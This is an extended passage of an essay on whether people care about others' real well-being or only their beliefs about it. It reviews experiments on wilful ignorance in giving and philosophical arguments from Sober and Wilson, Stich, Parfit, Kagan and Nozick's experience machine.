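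Psychologists have also challenged the claim that empathic helping is selfless. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship When One Into One Equals Oneness*, suggest that people see part of themselves in those they are close to, so someone who helps a close friend may partly be helping himself. Even if this is right, it doesn't mean the helper cares only about his beliefs. A daughter who sees her father as part of herself has a reason to want him actually to be well, just as she has a reason to want her own heart to be healthy. The dispute is about whether she wants this for his sake or her own, and most of the experiments on empathy were designed to settle that question.

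### Choosing not to know before deciding

A person who avoids information before making a decision gives up the chance to do better for someone else. Dana, Weber and Kuang used this fact in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) to ask whether generosity in experiments is evidence of concern for how others fare. In their experiment, one participant chose between two payments for herself and an anonymous partner. Option A paid her $6 and the partner $1, while option B paid each of them $5.

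In another version, she didn't know at first what the partner would get. Option A still paid her $6 and option B $5. A coin toss had determined whether the partner's payments were the same as before or swapped, with A paying the partner $5 and B paying the partner $1. She could click a button to find out which, for free.

Suppose she values a dollar for her partner as much as w dollars for herself. With visible payoffs, she will choose B if the partner's extra $4 is worth more to her than the dollar she loses, which means that w is above 0.25. With hidden payoffs, either option gives the partner $3 on average, so without clicking she should take the $6. If she clicks, there is a probability of one half that she finds a conflict between her interests and her partner's, and can then choose B instead. Clicking is therefore worth

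½(4w − 1)

to her if w is above 0.25, and nothing otherwise. At w = 0.5 it is worth 50 cents. So anyone who strictly prefers the fair option when she can see the payoffs, and cares only about the payoffs, has a reason to click. The same is true if she cares only about an honest estimate of what her partner gets, because better information raises the estimate she can expect to end up with by letting her make a better choice.

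Larson and Capra (2009) report in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* that 74 per cent of people in the original experiment chose the fair option when they could see the payoffs. Only 37 per cent did when the payoffs started out hidden and there was in fact a conflict. About half didn't click to reveal the payoffs, and of those, all who were in the conflict case took the $6.

Larson and Capra wondered whether people had skipped the button because clicking it took effort, delayed their payment or required an action when skipping it required none. They replaced the computers with paper folders labelled "reveal" and "do not reveal", so that both choices took the same effort and time. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. Half of the 54 students made the decisions. Of these, 78 per cent chose fairly when the payoffs were visible, and 22 per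 cent did when the payoffs were hidden and the players' interests conflicted. The effect persisted despite the changes, although these percentages come from very small groups.

Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. They found that when participants could choose whether to learn how their decision would affect someone else, 40 per cent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants had it from the start.

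| | Fair choices with visible payoffs | Fair choices with hidden payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 74% | 37% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% |
| Vu and colleagues | 55% | 39% |

In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, two members of the team explain why they think some of this ignorance is deliberate. People who asked for the information were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who received it without asking. The two argue that there would have been no real difference if confusion, laziness or indifference were the only causes of ignorance.

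This is convincing for confusion and laziness if neither is related to how altruistic a person is, but it doesn't work for indifference. People who don't care what their partner gets have no use for the information, so those who ask for it should be more altruistic than average. If everyone who stayed ignorant were indifferent, the 55 per cent who are altruistic would all be among the 60 per cent who asked, and about 92 per cent of those who asked would choose fairly. The actual figure is about 62 per cent.

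The same figures give a rough idea of how many people who stayed ignorant would have chosen fairly if they had known. Of the 60 per cent of participants who asked, 62 per cent chose fairly, which is about 37 per cent of all participants. If people respond to information in the same way whether they ask for it or not, another 18 per cent of all participants would have chosen fairly if they had known, or nearly half of those who stayed ignorant. Indifference can't explain why these people didn't ask, but several other things could.

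### Comfort, excuses and inattention

Some people may avoid information because they enjoy thinking that others are doing well. If such a person takes the $6 without looking, she can believe that her partner got $5. This is the kind of motive Niehaus describes, and it concerns a belief about the partner.

Others may want an excuse. Suppose a participant would feel $2 worth of guilt if she took the $6 knowing that it cost her partner $4. When she can see a conflict, she chooses the fair option, because $5 is better than $6 − $2. When the payoffs are hidden, she gets $6 by not looking. If she looks, she gets $6 or $5 with equal probability, for an average of $5.50, so she would pay up to 50 cents to avoid the information. She doesn't have to believe that her partner did well, as long as she doesn't know that she is doing harm.

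An excuse may protect a belief about oneself. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews research in economics that treats identity as a set of beliefs about one's own traits, values and ties to others, which people may protect by avoiding information. On this view, the hidden variable that matters to the participant is her own kindness. When she can see the payoffs, her choice is a signal of her kindness, as the students' tolerance of cold water was a signal of the state of their hearts. By staying ignorant of the payoffs, she can take the money without producing a bad signal.

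The excuse has other versions. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, distinguish between fear of looking bad to others, a sense that fairness is less of a norm in the situation, and expected guilt. They point out that not looking can have innocent explanations, such as being short of time or not wanting to pry, which makes a person's intentions harder to infer. Larson and Capra's procedure gave participants no reason to worry about what the experimenters thought of them individually, but guilt and a change in the perceived norm could still have influenced their choices.

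Wanting comfort and wanting an excuse lead to different behaviour when the decision-maker has no money at stake. She doesn't need an excuse then, because she can look and choose the fair option without losing anything. But if she wants to believe that everyone did well, she still has a reason not to look.

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, made this comparison in six studies with 6,421 participants. In their control condition, a third person received the money that would have gone to the decision-maker. Between 62 and 73 per cent of decision-makers avoided the information when they were paid, and between 41 and 56 per cent still avoided it when they weren't. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference to image concerns, meaning a wish to appear less selfish to oneself or to others. These concerns account for between 14 and 34 per cent of the avoidance,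 depending on the study.

They looked for the other causes by changing the payoffs and the way they asked the question. In one variant, the first person got the same amount whatever the decision-maker chose. Nobody's interests conflicted, and the best possible result was equally good in either state, so there was no bad news to fear. In another, participants had to say whether they wanted the information before they could choose a payment, whereas in the original procedure they could skip the question by choosing a payment. The results below are from a single study.

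| Condition | Share who avoided the information |
|---|---|
| Decision-maker and another person are paid | 65% |
| Two other people are paid | 52% |
| Two other people are paid, with no conflict and no bad news | 45% |
| The same, but participants must say whether they want the information | 20% |

The drop from 52 to 45 per cent could easily be due to chance, but when Exley and Kessler combined two studies, the difference was 10 percentage points and statistically clear. This difference would include any effect of comfort, as well as any effect of disliking having to favour one person over another. The largest drop came from making people answer the question, which suggests that many who skipped the information were confused, inattentive or unwilling to go through another screen.

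The steps in the table aren't fixed shares of the avoidance, because the causes may interact. In a different study, Exley and Kessler made people answer the question but left the decision-maker's own money at stake, and avoidance fell from 65 to 21 per cent. That is almost as low as the 20 per cent who avoided the information when nobody had any reason to want an excuse. The comparison is between different groups of participants, but it suggests that people use ignorance as an excuse mainly when they can treat it as an oversight. Larson and Capra's results suggest otherwise, because 53 per cent of their decision-makers opened a folder marked "do not reveal". But their study was much smaller, and its participants handled real envelopes of cash on a university campus.

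Another condition shows that avoidance may be weak evidence of what people care about. Exley and Kessler paid both amounts to the decision-maker herself. Option A was worth 70 cents or $1.10 to her in total, and option B was worth $1.00 or 60 cents. Without information, she could expect at most 90 cents, from option A. With it, she could expect $1.05. Yet 55 per cent of participants skipped the free information, which nobody would take as evidence that they didn't care about their own money.

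When participants could see the payoffs and the choice cost nobody anything, 92 per cent chose the option that was better for the other person and 8 per cent chose the worse one. People who didn't care would have picked the worse option about half the time by chance, so probably at most about 16 per cent were indifferent or hostile. Yet nearly half of the participants in comparable conditions didn't bother to find out which option was better. Most of those who didn't find out seem to have cared at least slightly about the other person, but not enough to overcome a small obstacle.

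Decision-makers avoided information at almost the same rate when both amounts went to them (55 per cent) as when both went to other people (56 per cent). This is evidence against the possibility that people pay less attention when they have no money at stake, which would make the control condition misleading. Exley and Kessler warn against reading too much into their exact percentages, which vary from study to study.

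Their method compares different people, so it can't show whether the same person would be fair if she knew and selfish if she could avoid knowing. The newest study, *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026), follows individuals. In it, 878 people made a series of decisions over ten days. Each person divided money between herself and a charity, and between two charities. In one of the decisions about two charities, she chose between a fair division and a larger total. In another, one charity got the same amount under both options and the other got more under one of them. She made each type of decision once with all the payoffs visible and once with some hidden.

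| Decision | Share who stayed ignorant | Shift in choices when payoffs could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself or a charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Two charities, fairness or a larger total | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Two charities, one option clearly better | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

People stayed ignorant about as often when they had to choose between charities' interests as when their own money was at stake. In the middle row, they had no selfish choice to excuse, so a dislike of hard choices is a plausible explanation. In the bottom row, the choice wasn't hard either, so the remaining explanations are inattention or lack of interest.

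About 17 per cent of the participants chose generously when they could see what the charity would get and selfishly when they could avoid seeing it. Some of them may have been seeking an excuse, but about a quarter looked at the payoffs before choosing selfishly. Another 3 per cent switched in the opposite direction, which excuse-seeking can't explain, so some of the 17 per cent were probably just inconsistent.

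The clearest cases are people who avoided information only when their own money was at stake, and who were generous when they couldn't avoid it. They made up 21 per cent of the people who stayed ignorant when deciding between themselves and a charity. Exley and Kessler's method would have put the figure at 9 per cent. Another third of the choices to stay ignorant came from people who did so in every kind of decision.

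The team also criticises an inference it attributes to Vu and colleagues, that ignorance must be selfish because people who stay ignorant usually take more money for themselves. Once someone decides not to look, the other side's expected payment is the same under both options, so she has no reason to take less. She will take the larger payment whether she avoided the information to excuse herself, to escape a hard choice or because she wasn't paying attention.

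Some people avoided information only when choosing between a fair division and a larger total for two charities. They were more generous than average by other measures. The researchers suggest that they may have been leaving to chance a decision where either option was morally defensible. Someone can therefore avoid a fact because she cares about both parties it affects.

The percentages are uncertain. A fifth of the original participants dropped out, and they tended to be less generous and conscientious than those who stayed. People also avoided information less as the study went on, which may be why ignorance was so much rarer than the 40 per cent in the meta-analysis. The researchers inferred motives from patterns of choices, but a person who avoided information only once may have been distracted that day. Still, two very different methods led to the same conclusion, that excuses explain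 some of the ignorance but probably less than half.

*Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, a registered study running through 2026, puts artificial decision-makers in the same game and records whether they choose to learn the other party's payoff. Judging by its title, the study aims to test how they behave without a self-image to protect. AI systems differ from people in many other ways, so a difference in behaviour would not by itself show that self-image causes people to remain ignorant.

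None of the experiments with hidden payoffs can distinguish concern for the partner's payoff from concern for an honest estimate of it, since both give people the same reasons to look and to choose fairly. But the experiments can show that some people who choose fairly when they have to look don't care enough about the partner's payoff, in either sense, to find out what it is when looking is optional. Their fair choices are hard to regard as pure concern for the partner, and probably come partly from a sense of what the situation requires.

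### When others would help anyway

People can show that they want to be the one who helps, rather than wanting someone to get help, by giving when their gift makes no difference. Suppose an experimenter will make up the difference between Don's gift to a charity and $10, so that if Don gives $3, the experimenter gives $7. Don's gift can't improve the charity's finances or his honest estimate of them, and it doesn't help him deceive himself about them either.

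Crumpler and Grossman ran an experiment of this kind in 2008 to test for warm glow, and many participants gave anyway. This is good evidence that people value giving apart from what it achieves, but it doesn't show why. Don may want to do his part, to think of himself as generous, to look generous to the experimenter, or even to save the experimenter $3. He may also care about the charity, since someone who wants both to help and to be a helper will give in this experiment because of the second wish alone.

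Fahrenwaldt and colleagues describe a related treatment from the original experiment on hidden information. Several people each choose between a selfish and a fair option, and the fair result happens if at least one of them chooses it. Don's choice then matters only if everyone else chooses selfishly, when he faces the same trade-off as he would alone. If he cares only about what each person ends up with, he should choose as he would alone, however likely he thinks it is that someone else will be fair.

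People chose selfishly more often in a group than alone. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues attribute this to a diffusion of responsibility. They think ignorance has little to do with it, because when the result is selfish, everyone can tell what each person chose. The behaviour also doesn't fit a concern for the recipient or for an honest estimate of how the recipient fares. It would make sense if Don cares how much of the blame falls on him, or if he expects someone else to take care of the problem and doesn't think about the case in which nobody does.

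### What donors want to know about their gifts

Outside the laboratory, donors can usually find out more about a charity than they do. In a 2012 survey, only 3 per cent of donors said they had compared how well different charities use their money. *Dodging high impact behavior with motivated beliefs?* (Stehr, 2022) cites this figure, along with evidence from Jhunjhunwala (2021) that donors, too, like to avoid information about impact. Both findings fit the theory that donors are protecting a pleasant belief. However, the survey result could also arise because donors trust the charities they know, find comparisons difficult or have little time.

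In Fong and Oberholzer-Gee's experiment, by contrast, participants could pay to learn why a person was poor before deciding how much to give them, and some did. This is evidence that they wanted the gift to fit the recipient. It doesn't show that they wanted the recipient to be well off, because someone who wants to help only the deserving has just as much use for the information, and may use it to give less.

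Stehr tested directly whether donors distort their estimates of what a gift will do. Participants in an online experiment had $40 and could support either, both or neither of two projects providing children with vitamin A supplements. In the most important comparison, one project cost $4 and paid for 8 doses, while the other cost $16 and paid for 32. Participants knew the costs but had to estimate the number of doses from a brief look at a grid of pill symbols. Those who wanted to give little and still feel good had a reason to overestimate the doses from the cheap project and underestimate those from the expensive one.

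On average, they did. They slightly overestimated the small number of doses and clearly underestimated the large one. But the errors did not fit wishful thinking. They were no smaller when Stehr made the bonus for accuracy ten times as large, and they were about the same for people who only estimated the doses and knew they would not be asked to donate. The price of a donation did not significantly affect the errors either.

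A simpler explanation is that people were combining a hurried impression with a guess about what such grids usually contain. Ana did the same when her new estimate of her father's care fell between her old estimate and the nurse's figure. Anyone who does this tends to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones, whatever they hope for.

The experiment is a good test of whether a wish to give cheaply changes what people believe about a quantity they have just seen. It is a weaker test of Niehaus's theory that donors indulge in beliefs their evidence will never contradict, because it is much easier to be hopeful about a distant programme than about the number of pills on a screen. Stehr also measured what people believed, which would not reveal a wish to believe something if they failed to convince themselves of it.

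The donations give some indication of what people wanted. Both projects cost 50 cents a dose, so someone who valued every dose at more than that should have supported both, and someone who valued every dose at less should have supported neither. The median participant supported only the $4 project. She may mostly have wanted to have given something, although she may also have minded giving the last dollars more than the first. But people responded more strongly to the number of doses than to the price, which is hard to explain if they cared only about having given.

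When people were asked to estimate the doses before deciding instead of afterwards, their estimates stayed the same, but the share who supported both projects rose by 6 percentage points from 15 per cent. Stehr concludes that people have trouble combining information about costs and benefits across projects. A donor may care about children's health and have a reasonable estimate of what each gift would do, but not use the estimate unless something prompts her to think about it.

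### Misreading a partner when the truth would hurt

Strangers in an experiment can avoid learning a fact by not clicking a button. It's harder for people who live together to avoid signals about each other, but they can fail to interpret them. In a 1995 study by Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone, dating partners discussed attractive strangers as possible dates in front of each other, then watched a recording of the conversation and tried to infer what the other had been thinking and feeling. They were less accurate when the truth was likely to threaten the relationship.

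People here seem to prefer a pleasant estimate to an accurate one, which is evidence against their caring strongly about accuracy on every subject. But the partners may also have misread each other because they were upset, since distress makes it hard to pay attention to anything.

Even if the misreading was motivated, the motive could be a concern for the relationship itself. Suppose a man feels a passing attraction to a stranger that will come to nothing if his girlfriend doesn't notice it. If she does notice, they will quarrel and may separate. Good's theorem assumes that getting information doesn't change the facts one cares about, but here her beliefs affect how the relationship turns out. If she wants it to last, she may therefore do better not to know, though not knowing would hurt her if the attraction were serious and she could have done something about it.

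Paying partners for accurate guesses, as Stehr paid donors, would help distinguish distress from a wish not to know. A large enough bonus should improve the guesses of someone who is avoiding an unpleasant thought, but it would do much less for someone too upset to concentrate. The bonus would not show whether a person who avoids the thought is protecting her peace of mind or her relationship. To find out, researchers could tell her that she and her partner will separate next month whatever happens, and see whether she still prefers not to know.

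## What speaks for caring about the state itself?

Experiments haven't distinguished people who want someone else to be well from people who want an honest belief that the other person is well. There are other reasons to think we care about the state itself, or that we should. One evolutionary argument is that a parent who wants her child to be well will look after it more reliably than a parent who wants her own comfort. Moral philosophers have asked whether something we never find out about can be good or bad for us, and whether we have reason to want it anyway.

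### A parent who wants to feel better

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made the evolutionary argument in their book *Unto Others* (1998). They were defending psychological altruism, the view that people sometimes have an ultimate, or intrinsic, desire for someone else's well-being.

Biologists use "altruism" differently, for behaviour that lowers an organism's own fitness and raises another's, where fitness is roughly the number of descendants it will have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains that neither kind of altruism implies the other. A plant can be an altruist in the biologists' sense without wanting anything. A mother who wants her baby to thrive for the baby's sake is a psychological altruist, but feeding it isn't altruism in the biologists' sense, because it increases the number of her descendants.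 So the fact that natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants doesn't show that everyone's ultimate motives are selfish.

Sober and Wilson compared altruism with hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. They assumed that evolution somehow had to make human parents want to help their children, and asked which arrangement would do this best. In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich (2006) sets out their argument in more detail and distinguishes two kinds of hedonist.

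| | Altruist | Hedonist who wants to stop feeling bad | Hedonist who wants to avoid feeling bad later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the child needs help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feels bad, and knows why | Not required | Yes | Not required |
| Believes something about her own feelings | Not required | "Helping will stop this feeling" | "If I don't help, I will feel bad" |
| Desire to help the child | Ultimate | Instrumental | Instrumental |
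| Believes that a certain action would help most | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three parents act on an estimate. If a feverish baby lies quietly, none of them will help, and if they all believe in a useless remedy, they will all use it. But the hedonists' help depends on additional steps. A parent who wants to stop feeling bad may not feel bad enough to leave a warm bed, or may blame her misery on lack of sleep. Either hedonist may stop believing that helping affects how she feels.

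There may also be an easier way to feel better. Suppose ending his distress at his baby's crying is worth 50 to a father. Getting up would end it but take effort he values at 20, while earplugs would remove 45 of it for an effort of 2. If he wants only to feel better, the earplugs are worth 43 to him and getting up is worth 30. If he wants the baby to be comfortable and values that at 50, getting up is still worth 30, but the earplugs are worth −2. The earplugs resemble Ana's request for cheerful letters, because they improve what reaches the father and leave the baby as it was. Natural selection depends on whether the baby survives, so a parent who is good at comforting himself is likely to have fewer grandchildren.

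### Four arguments from reliability

Sober and Wilson gave four reasons to expect the altruistic arrangement to be more reliable. The first was that a hedonist won't feel the necessary pain every time she believes the child is in trouble. The second was that the pain and pleasure must also be the right size. A parent must get more pleasure from seeing her children do well than from eating chocolate ice cream, and arranging that "may require some tricky engineering".

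Stich replies that evolution has solved both problems elsewhere. It could have given us an ultimate desire to take precautions whenever we believe we are in danger, but it gave us fear instead. Fear sometimes fails to appear when we need it, and it must be much stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of stubbing a toe while running away, yet it works well enough. Stich also reports the philosopher Edouard Machery's point that an altruist has many ultimate desires, so evolution would also have to give the one for her child's welfare enough weight to prevail.

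The third argument was that two motives are better than one. Suppose a parent notices 95 per cent of the occasions when her child needs help. Once she notices, a desire for the child's welfare would lead her to help 95 per cent of the time, and a desire to stop feeling bad would do so 90 per cent of the time. Overall, she helps on 90 per cent of occasions with only the first desire, 86 per cent with only the second, and 94.5 per cent with both if they work independently. The second motive is therefore a useful backup, though it can't help when she fails to notice the need. Stich objects that backups have drawbacks, which is presumably why we have one heart and one liver, and that Sober and Wilson don't show that the benefits of this backup would outweigh its drawbacks.

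Their fourth argument is the best. A hedonist who gets up to comfort her baby and feels no better may be less willing to get up next time. Stich points out that this depends on how she explains the disappointment. If she decides that she chose the wrong remedy, she can still believe that the right one would have made her feel better. But she could also lose that belief. Suppose she starts out 99 per cent sure that helping generally relieves her distress. If it does, half her nights with a colicky baby will leave her miserable anyway, and if it doesn't, nine in ten will. Each miserable night then multiplies by 1.8 the odds that helping does nothing for her. After eight in a row, she thinks it slightly more likely than not that helping is useless to her, and she has largely lost her reason for getting up. An altruist may lose faith in a remedy after the same eight nights, but she still has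 a reason to try another.

### Beliefs that evidence can't shift

Stich calls this argument powerful and original, but he isn't persuaded by it. It assumes that a hedonist's belief about helping and her own feelings is an ordinary one, which other beliefs can overturn. But the mind also seems to contain belief-like states that are much harder to change, which Stich calls sub-doxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition hold that speakers follow grammatical rules they can't report, and a speaker with a mistaken theory of those rules goes on talking as before. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke argue that children are born with assumptions about physical objects that continue to affect their judgments even after they have learned contradictory theories.

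If "I will feel bad if I don't help my child" is a state of this kind, no number of miserable nights will remove it. The parent's desire to help is still instrumental, but just as dependable as an altruist's. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson have given no evidence that parents aren't hedonists.

His reply works better for the hedonist who wants to avoid feeling bad later than for the one who wants to end his present distress. The father with the earplugs can be unshakably sure that getting up would stop his distress and still prefer the earplugs, because they stop most of it with less effort. To be as reliable as an altruist, he has to want to avoid feeling bad later and hold a fixed assumption that he will feel bad unless he helps, which rules out other remedies.

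However, such a father would be very hard to tell from an altruist. Suppose we offer either to cure his child and then make him forget the offer, or to leave the child ill and make him believe it is well. If his assumption really is immune to evidence, he will accept the cure, because he can't come to believe that he would feel fine without it. So Stich's objection succeeds against the claim that evolution must have produced altruists, but it saves hedonism by describing a parent whose conduct follows the child's real condition as closely as an altruist's does.

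### Is selfishness too hard to calculate?

Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that either arrangement would use less energy. But in *Altruism, egoism, or neither* (2016), Armin Schulz argues that some motivations to help take more thinking than others, and that organisms often face pressure to move away from pure egoism.

Piccinini and Schulz (2018) argue in *The Ways of Altruism* that whether helping someone is advantageous depends, among other things, on how closely related they are, whether they will return the favour, and whether others will reward helpers or punish those who refuse. On their account, an egoist has to work this out from her own interests each time, and she usually lacks the information. She can do this for a simple exchange of favours, but she often cannot predict what a stranger will do. Evolution therefore has to rely on shortcuts that are good enough most of the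 time.

An automatic response is the simplest shortcut. Piccinini and Schulz think it should be our default explanation of helping, rather than selfishness, because automatic responses came first and are easier for evolution to produce. The cells of a body, for example, help one another without wanting anything. A desire works better when the need is easy to recognise but there are many ways to meet it, as with a hungry, frightened or injured child. A built-in desire to help one's offspring then saves the parent from calculating whether to help and lets her reason about how.

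An egoist may also decline to help when evolution would favour helping. Suppose a woman can either raise one more child of her own or enable her sister to raise five more. A niece or nephew shares on average half as many of her genes as her own child would, so natural selection would weigh the five the same as two and a half of her own. If she is an egoist whose pleasures and pains reflect only her own reproductive success, she will choose the one child. Piccinini and Schulz think an egoist's feelings are unlikely to reflect her relatives' reproductive success as well.

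Other desires to help are learned. A wolf or a vampire bat lives among animals that may cooperate or freeload, and it can't know at birth which of them deserve help. If conditions are stable within its lifetime, it can learn through rewards whom to help, and then want to help them without calculating what it will get in return. Piccinini and Schulz call this nonclassical altruism, because the desire comes from a mechanism that evolved for the animal's own benefit. They call altruism classical if the desire doesn't come from such a mechanism, as with a built-in desire to help kin.

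In both kinds the animal ultimately wants another to do well. How a desire began doesn't determine what it is for. Someone who learned the piano to please her parents may now play in an empty house because she loves the music. A daughter whose family praised her for kindness may have learned to want her father to be well, and may now want it even when nobody will know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in describing this theory, also counts a desire to help as nonclassical altruism when someone derives it from self-interest by reasoning. Piccinini and Schulz's own definition requires an ultimate desire. Their definition works better here, because a parent who helps only as a means to something else will still prefer the earplugs.

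The argument from efficiency is convincing against an egoist who calculates everything, but much less so against Stich's hedonist. He has a fixed assumption that he will feel bad unless he helps, which adds only one short step to his reasoning, and he needn't estimate anyone's chance of returning a favour. Piccinini and Schulz don't claim that their case is conclusive. Stich (2013), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, thinks it may be premature even to look for such explanations, because it is far from clear that psychological altruism exists. At most, the evolutionary arguments make a concern for the state more plausible than it would be if selfishness were the natural starting point. They also don't show whether the concern is worth having, since we have evolved many desires that we would be better off without.

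### The stranger on the train

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train. She tells him about her ambitions and her fears of failing, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. In a related case, the stranger has a disease that people believe to be fatal, and is later cured without Parfit knowing.

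Parfit used the second case to criticise a theory of welfare (how well a person's life is going). On this theory, anything that satisfies a person's desires is good for that person. Since he wanted the stranger to recover, the theory implies that the cure makes his own life go better, even though it happens without his knowledge and affects nothing he will ever do or feel. Parfit found this implausible, and most people would probably agree.

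Parfit's objection depends on a concern for something he never finds out. In his example, he wants the stranger to be well, whether or not he learns of it. If he had wanted only to hear good news of the stranger, the cure would have left his desire unsatisfied, and the theory would not have implied that he benefited. It also seems clear that he has a reason to want the stranger to recover, because recovery is good for the stranger. Parfit denies only that it benefits Parfit himself, so his objection does not show that caring about what we never find out is pointless.

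One way to repair the theory is to count only desires about a person's own life, which Parfit calls the Success Theory. On this theory, satisfying Ana's wish that her father be well might not affect her welfare, while satisfying her wish to be a good daughter to him would. The line is not sharp, because if her father dies of something she should have noticed, neither wish is satisfied. But wherever we draw it, Ana has some desires whose satisfaction benefits her and others whose satisfaction doesn't.

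### The deceived businessman

The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies contented, believing that his family loved him, his community respected him and his company was sound. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours pretended to like him for what they could get, and his partner was stealing from the company.

Many people think that this man's life went badly for him, or at least much worse than that of a second man who had the same experiences but was not deceived. This is a judgment about his welfare. The case also assumes that he wanted his family to love him, which they didn't. If he had wanted only to feel loved, he would have had everything he wanted. He also seems to have had good reason to want real affection. Suppose that as a young man he could have chosen which of the two lives to lead, knowing that he would forget the choice. It would hardly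 have been foolish to choose the one in which his family loved him.

One can consistently hold that a secret betrayal harmed the businessman but that the stranger's secret recovery did nothing for Parfit, because the deception was part of the businessman's own life, whereas the recovery was part of the stranger's.

Others think that the businessman suffered no harm. They accept what philosophers call the experience requirement, which says that nothing can make a person better or worse off unless it affects that person's experience. A good argument for it is that a benefit ought to make some difference to the person who gets it, and the two businessmen could have been alike in every thought, feeling and cell of their bodies. Kagan himself has suggested that we might separate how well off a man is from how well his life is going, so that the deceived businessman is well off although his life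 is going badly.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued against the requirement in his essay *Death* (1970). He said that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because we think it is bad to be betrayed. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it makes people unhappy, it would be hard to explain why the discovery should upset us. This describes the betrayed person's view well, but a defender of the requirement can reply that the person is upset because something he wanted to be true has turned out to be false, and that not everything a person wants is good for him, as in Parfit's example of the stranger.

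### What the experience requirement leaves open

One might argue that if the experience requirement is true, Ana has no reason to care about her father's health except as it affects what she will think and feel.

1. Only what affects Ana's experience can benefit her.
2. If she never hears from her father again, his health will not affect her experience.
3. So his health will not benefit her.
4. Ana wants only what benefits her.
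5. So she doesn't want him to be well.

The experience requirement supplies only the first step. It doesn't support the fourth, egoism, which is the claim in dispute. If we replace "wants" with "has reason to want", the fourth step becomes the claim that a person has no reason to care about anything except her own good. That claim needs its own argument, and few people believe it when they think about someone they love.

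The requirement even gives Ana a reason to care about something beyond her own beliefs. Her father's pain affects his experience, so it is bad for him by the strictest version of the requirement, and it is hidden from her. If she wants things to go well for him, she should care about how he feels, and her idea of how he feels is at best evidence of that. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, and who cares about everyone's, is concerned almost entirely with hidden variables, because she will only ever feel her own.

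The requirement does affect which hidden variable Ana should care about. Suppose she learns that her father's oldest friend has been mocking him behind his back for years, and that her father will never find out. His welfare gives her a reason to mind if a betrayal can harm him without his knowing, but not if only his experience can be good or bad for him. So she may need to decide what his welfare consists of before she can say what she wants for him, but on either view his welfare is a fact about him.

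### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked what matters to us apart from how our lives feel from the inside. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, unaware that you were there, and think you were writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. He asked whether you should plug in for life, having chosen your experiences in advance.

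Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be people of a certain kind, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people have not made up.

Nozick asked what we would choose, and our answer is most directly evidence of what we want. Many philosophers have since used that answer against hedonism as a theory of welfare, arguing that if we would refuse to enter the machine, life in it must be worse for us. That inference assumes that we choose only with our own good in mind. Ana might agree that the machine would be best for her but stay out because her father needs her. Nozick tried to exclude such reasons by supposing that other people could plug in too, but people considering the case may be unable to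 ignore their families.

A refusal out of duty or love is a distraction for the theory of welfare, but it is some of the best evidence the case could provide of what people care about. The machine would let Ana believe that her father was thriving and that she visited him every week. If she stays out for his sake, she wants something she couldn't get from the belief.

A hedonist about motives can say that she refuses because the thought of abandoning her father is painful now, before the electrodes go on. That may be true, but a hedonist who thinks ahead should accept a few minutes of pain for a lifetime of bliss. The reply also doesn't explain why the thought is painful. As Butler's argument about pleasure suggests, the most likely explanation is that she cares about him.

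### What people say about the machine

Most people do refuse to plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers were averse to doing so, as were 71 per cent in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven.

But people may refuse for reasons unrelated to reality. They may distrust the machine, dislike the thought of the tank or prefer to keep the life they have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested the last possibility by reversing the offer. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave it. He told a third of them nothing about their real lives, a third that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle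 of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent of the first group chose reality, compared with 13 per cent of the prison group and 50 per cent of the artist group.

If everyone cared greatly about living in the real world, far more people should have left. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer one's present situation just because it is the present one. He argues that the same bias explains why people refuse Nozick's offer, so their refusal isn't evidence that they value contact with reality. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also thinks status quo bias is the best explanation.

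The bias accounts for some of the answers. Half the students turned down Monaco, where they would have had both reality and, presumably, a more enjoyable life. Neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure would explain that. But the results don't show that people place no value on reality. Let R be what reality is worth to a person, K what she would give to keep her present situation, and D how much more pleasant the machine is than real life. She refuses Nozick's offer if R + K is greater than D, and she leaves De Brigard's machine if R is greater than K + D. Reversing the offer moves K to the other side of the comparison.

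Suppose one person doesn't care about reality but is strongly attached to the life she has (R = 0, K = 40), and another cares about reality and is less attached to her present life (R = 50, K = 20). The values of D in the table are made up for illustration.

| Offer | First person | Second person | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine (D = 30) | Refuses | Refuses | 84% and 71% |
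| Leave for a real life without details (D = 0) | Stays | Leaves | 54% |
| Leave for prison (D = 80) | Stays | Stays | 13% |
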